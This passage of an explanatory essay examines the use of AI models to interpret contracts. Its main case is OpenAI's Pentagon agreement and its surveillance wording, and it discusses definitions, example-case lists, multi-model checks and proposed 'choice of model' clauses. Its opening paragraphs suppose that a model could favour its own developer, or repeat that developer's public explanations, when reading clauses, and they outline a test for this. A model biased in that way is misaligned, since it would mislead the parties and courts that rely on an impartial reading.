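None of the experiments on contract reading measured whether a model favours its developer, and the nearest evidence is weak. When three models applied OpenAI's own rules to answers from its models, OpenAI's o3 flagged about as many answers as Google's Gemini, so it was hardly more lenient. Claude flagged more, which might mean that it is harder on a competitor or simply stricter. Arbel and Hoffman tested whether a model has an advantage on questions written by a closely related model. When they removed from their panel the closest relative of the model that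 wrote the questions on the 119 contracts, average accuracy fell only from 87.4 to 86.6 per cent. That suggests familiar phrasing helps little, but nobody in that test had a stake in the answers.

A bias could go either way. A classifier that is lenient towards the Department would help OpenAI keep a customer, and a strict one would help it keep its public promises. A model may also have learned its developer's public explanations in training, so an OpenAI model could repeat the account of the surveillance clause in the company's FAQ, and Claude could repeat Anthropic's criticisms.

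Researchers could test with little effort whether models favour their own developer when interpreting contracts. They could write new clauses with two plausible readings, one of which favours the provider, and name the provider as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or an invented company. Models from the three real developers would then choose a reading. If GPT chose the provider's reading more often when the provider was named as OpenAI, and the other models did not, that would be evidence of bias. The published Pentagon wording would be a poor choice because models could recognise it even if the provider's name were changed. Until someone runs such a test, a company has reason to use another developer's model to interpret clauses that affect its own provider.

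### Clearer text and better checks

The most direct remedy is to define the disputed words. Tillipman suggests that a definition of "domestic surveillance" could cover results about citizens that are incidental but foreseeable, or that the contract could require special handling of such results. Either change would remove most of the argument about "intentionally". However, "foreseeable" is vague too, and a model has to apply a definition from one part of the contract to wording in another. Both parties also have to agree on the definition, and sometimes they chose a vague word because they could not agree on a precise one.

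Parties can find such disagreements before signing by working through example cases. The table shows four uses under a broad and a narrow reading of the words "surveillance", "intentionally" and "tracking".

| Use of the system | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Following one named citizen for a month through bought location data | prohibited | prohibited |
| One search of bought data for citizens who visited a certain mosque and booked a certain trip | prohibited | not prohibited |
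| A search for a foreign suspect's contacts that also returns citizens | prohibited if foreseeable | not prohibited |
| A request for profiles of the citizens that the search returned | prohibited | arguable |

An agreement could list example cases and state the result the parties intend for each. The list could also be used to test any model or person that later applies the contract. At least some of the cases must be ones where the competing readings give different results, or the list won't show which reading the parties intended. A reader may also treat the list as complete and infer that every other use is allowed, so the contract has to state that the cases are examples. In military work, the most useful cases may be classified.

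Disagreement among several models can flag unclear clauses for a lawyer, as it can flag unclear policy rules. Their agreement is less informative because models can make the same mistakes, as the table of shared errors shows. A rule engine would suit the parts of the Pentagon agreement that depend on recorded facts, such as which agency a user belongs to or whether the software runs in the cloud. It could not determine whether a search was intentional, and someone would first have to decide whether Cyber Command counts as an intelligence agency.

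Having lawyers review every clause is a tiny expense for a contract worth up to 200 million dollars, since 200 clauses at three minutes each take ten hours. Lawyers overlook things too, and skilled ones disagreed publicly about the two added surveillance sentences. Their review can find an ambiguity, but only the parties can remove it. That takes time, and OpenAI negotiated the February agreement in only a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal rushed.

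### Choice of model clauses

Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties decide in advance how a court should use AI if they have a dispute. A "choice of model" clause would name a model and a procedure for questions about missing or ambiguous terms, much as many contracts already name the governing law and some name a dictionary. Under their sample wording, the model's inferences would resolve disputes "in the first instance", which leaves room for a court to disagree. The parties could also agree not to put some questions to the model.

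The main advantage of choosing a model to interpret a contract is that, before signing, both sides can run the contract through it, see how it would fill each gap, and add a term wherever they dislike the result. A gap that remains after this check is less likely to be an oversight. Both sides might have been content with the model's answer, or one side might have disliked it and kept quiet to save the deal. Arbel and Hoffman think courts should treat these situations differently, and would let courts use evidence about how the parties drafted the contract to tell them apart.

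A clause that names a model to interpret the contract is difficult to draft. Models are discontinued, so the clause must specify whether a successor can replace the named one. Arbel and Hoffman would let an undated reference include later versions, but a new version may interpret the contract differently, and a model may change even under the same name. Parties could name a panel of models, but they would need a rule for ties, because the six models in the test of 119 contracts produced no majority answer on eight of them. The clause would also have to fix the prompt, because the wording of a question can reverse the answer. It is uncertain whether courts would accept such a clause, since it sets the method of interpretation.

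Choice of model clauses would be particularly awkward in an agreement like OpenAI's. The Department is unlikely to let any supplier's model decide which military uses are lawful, and each side could object to a model made by the other or by a competitor. The model would also need access to classified text and facts. Arbel and Hoffman warn against relying on models for one-off deals unless the parties have clearly asked for it, because a method that works from the text can miss important social context. A choice of model clause would show that the parties had asked for it, but the model could still miss that context.
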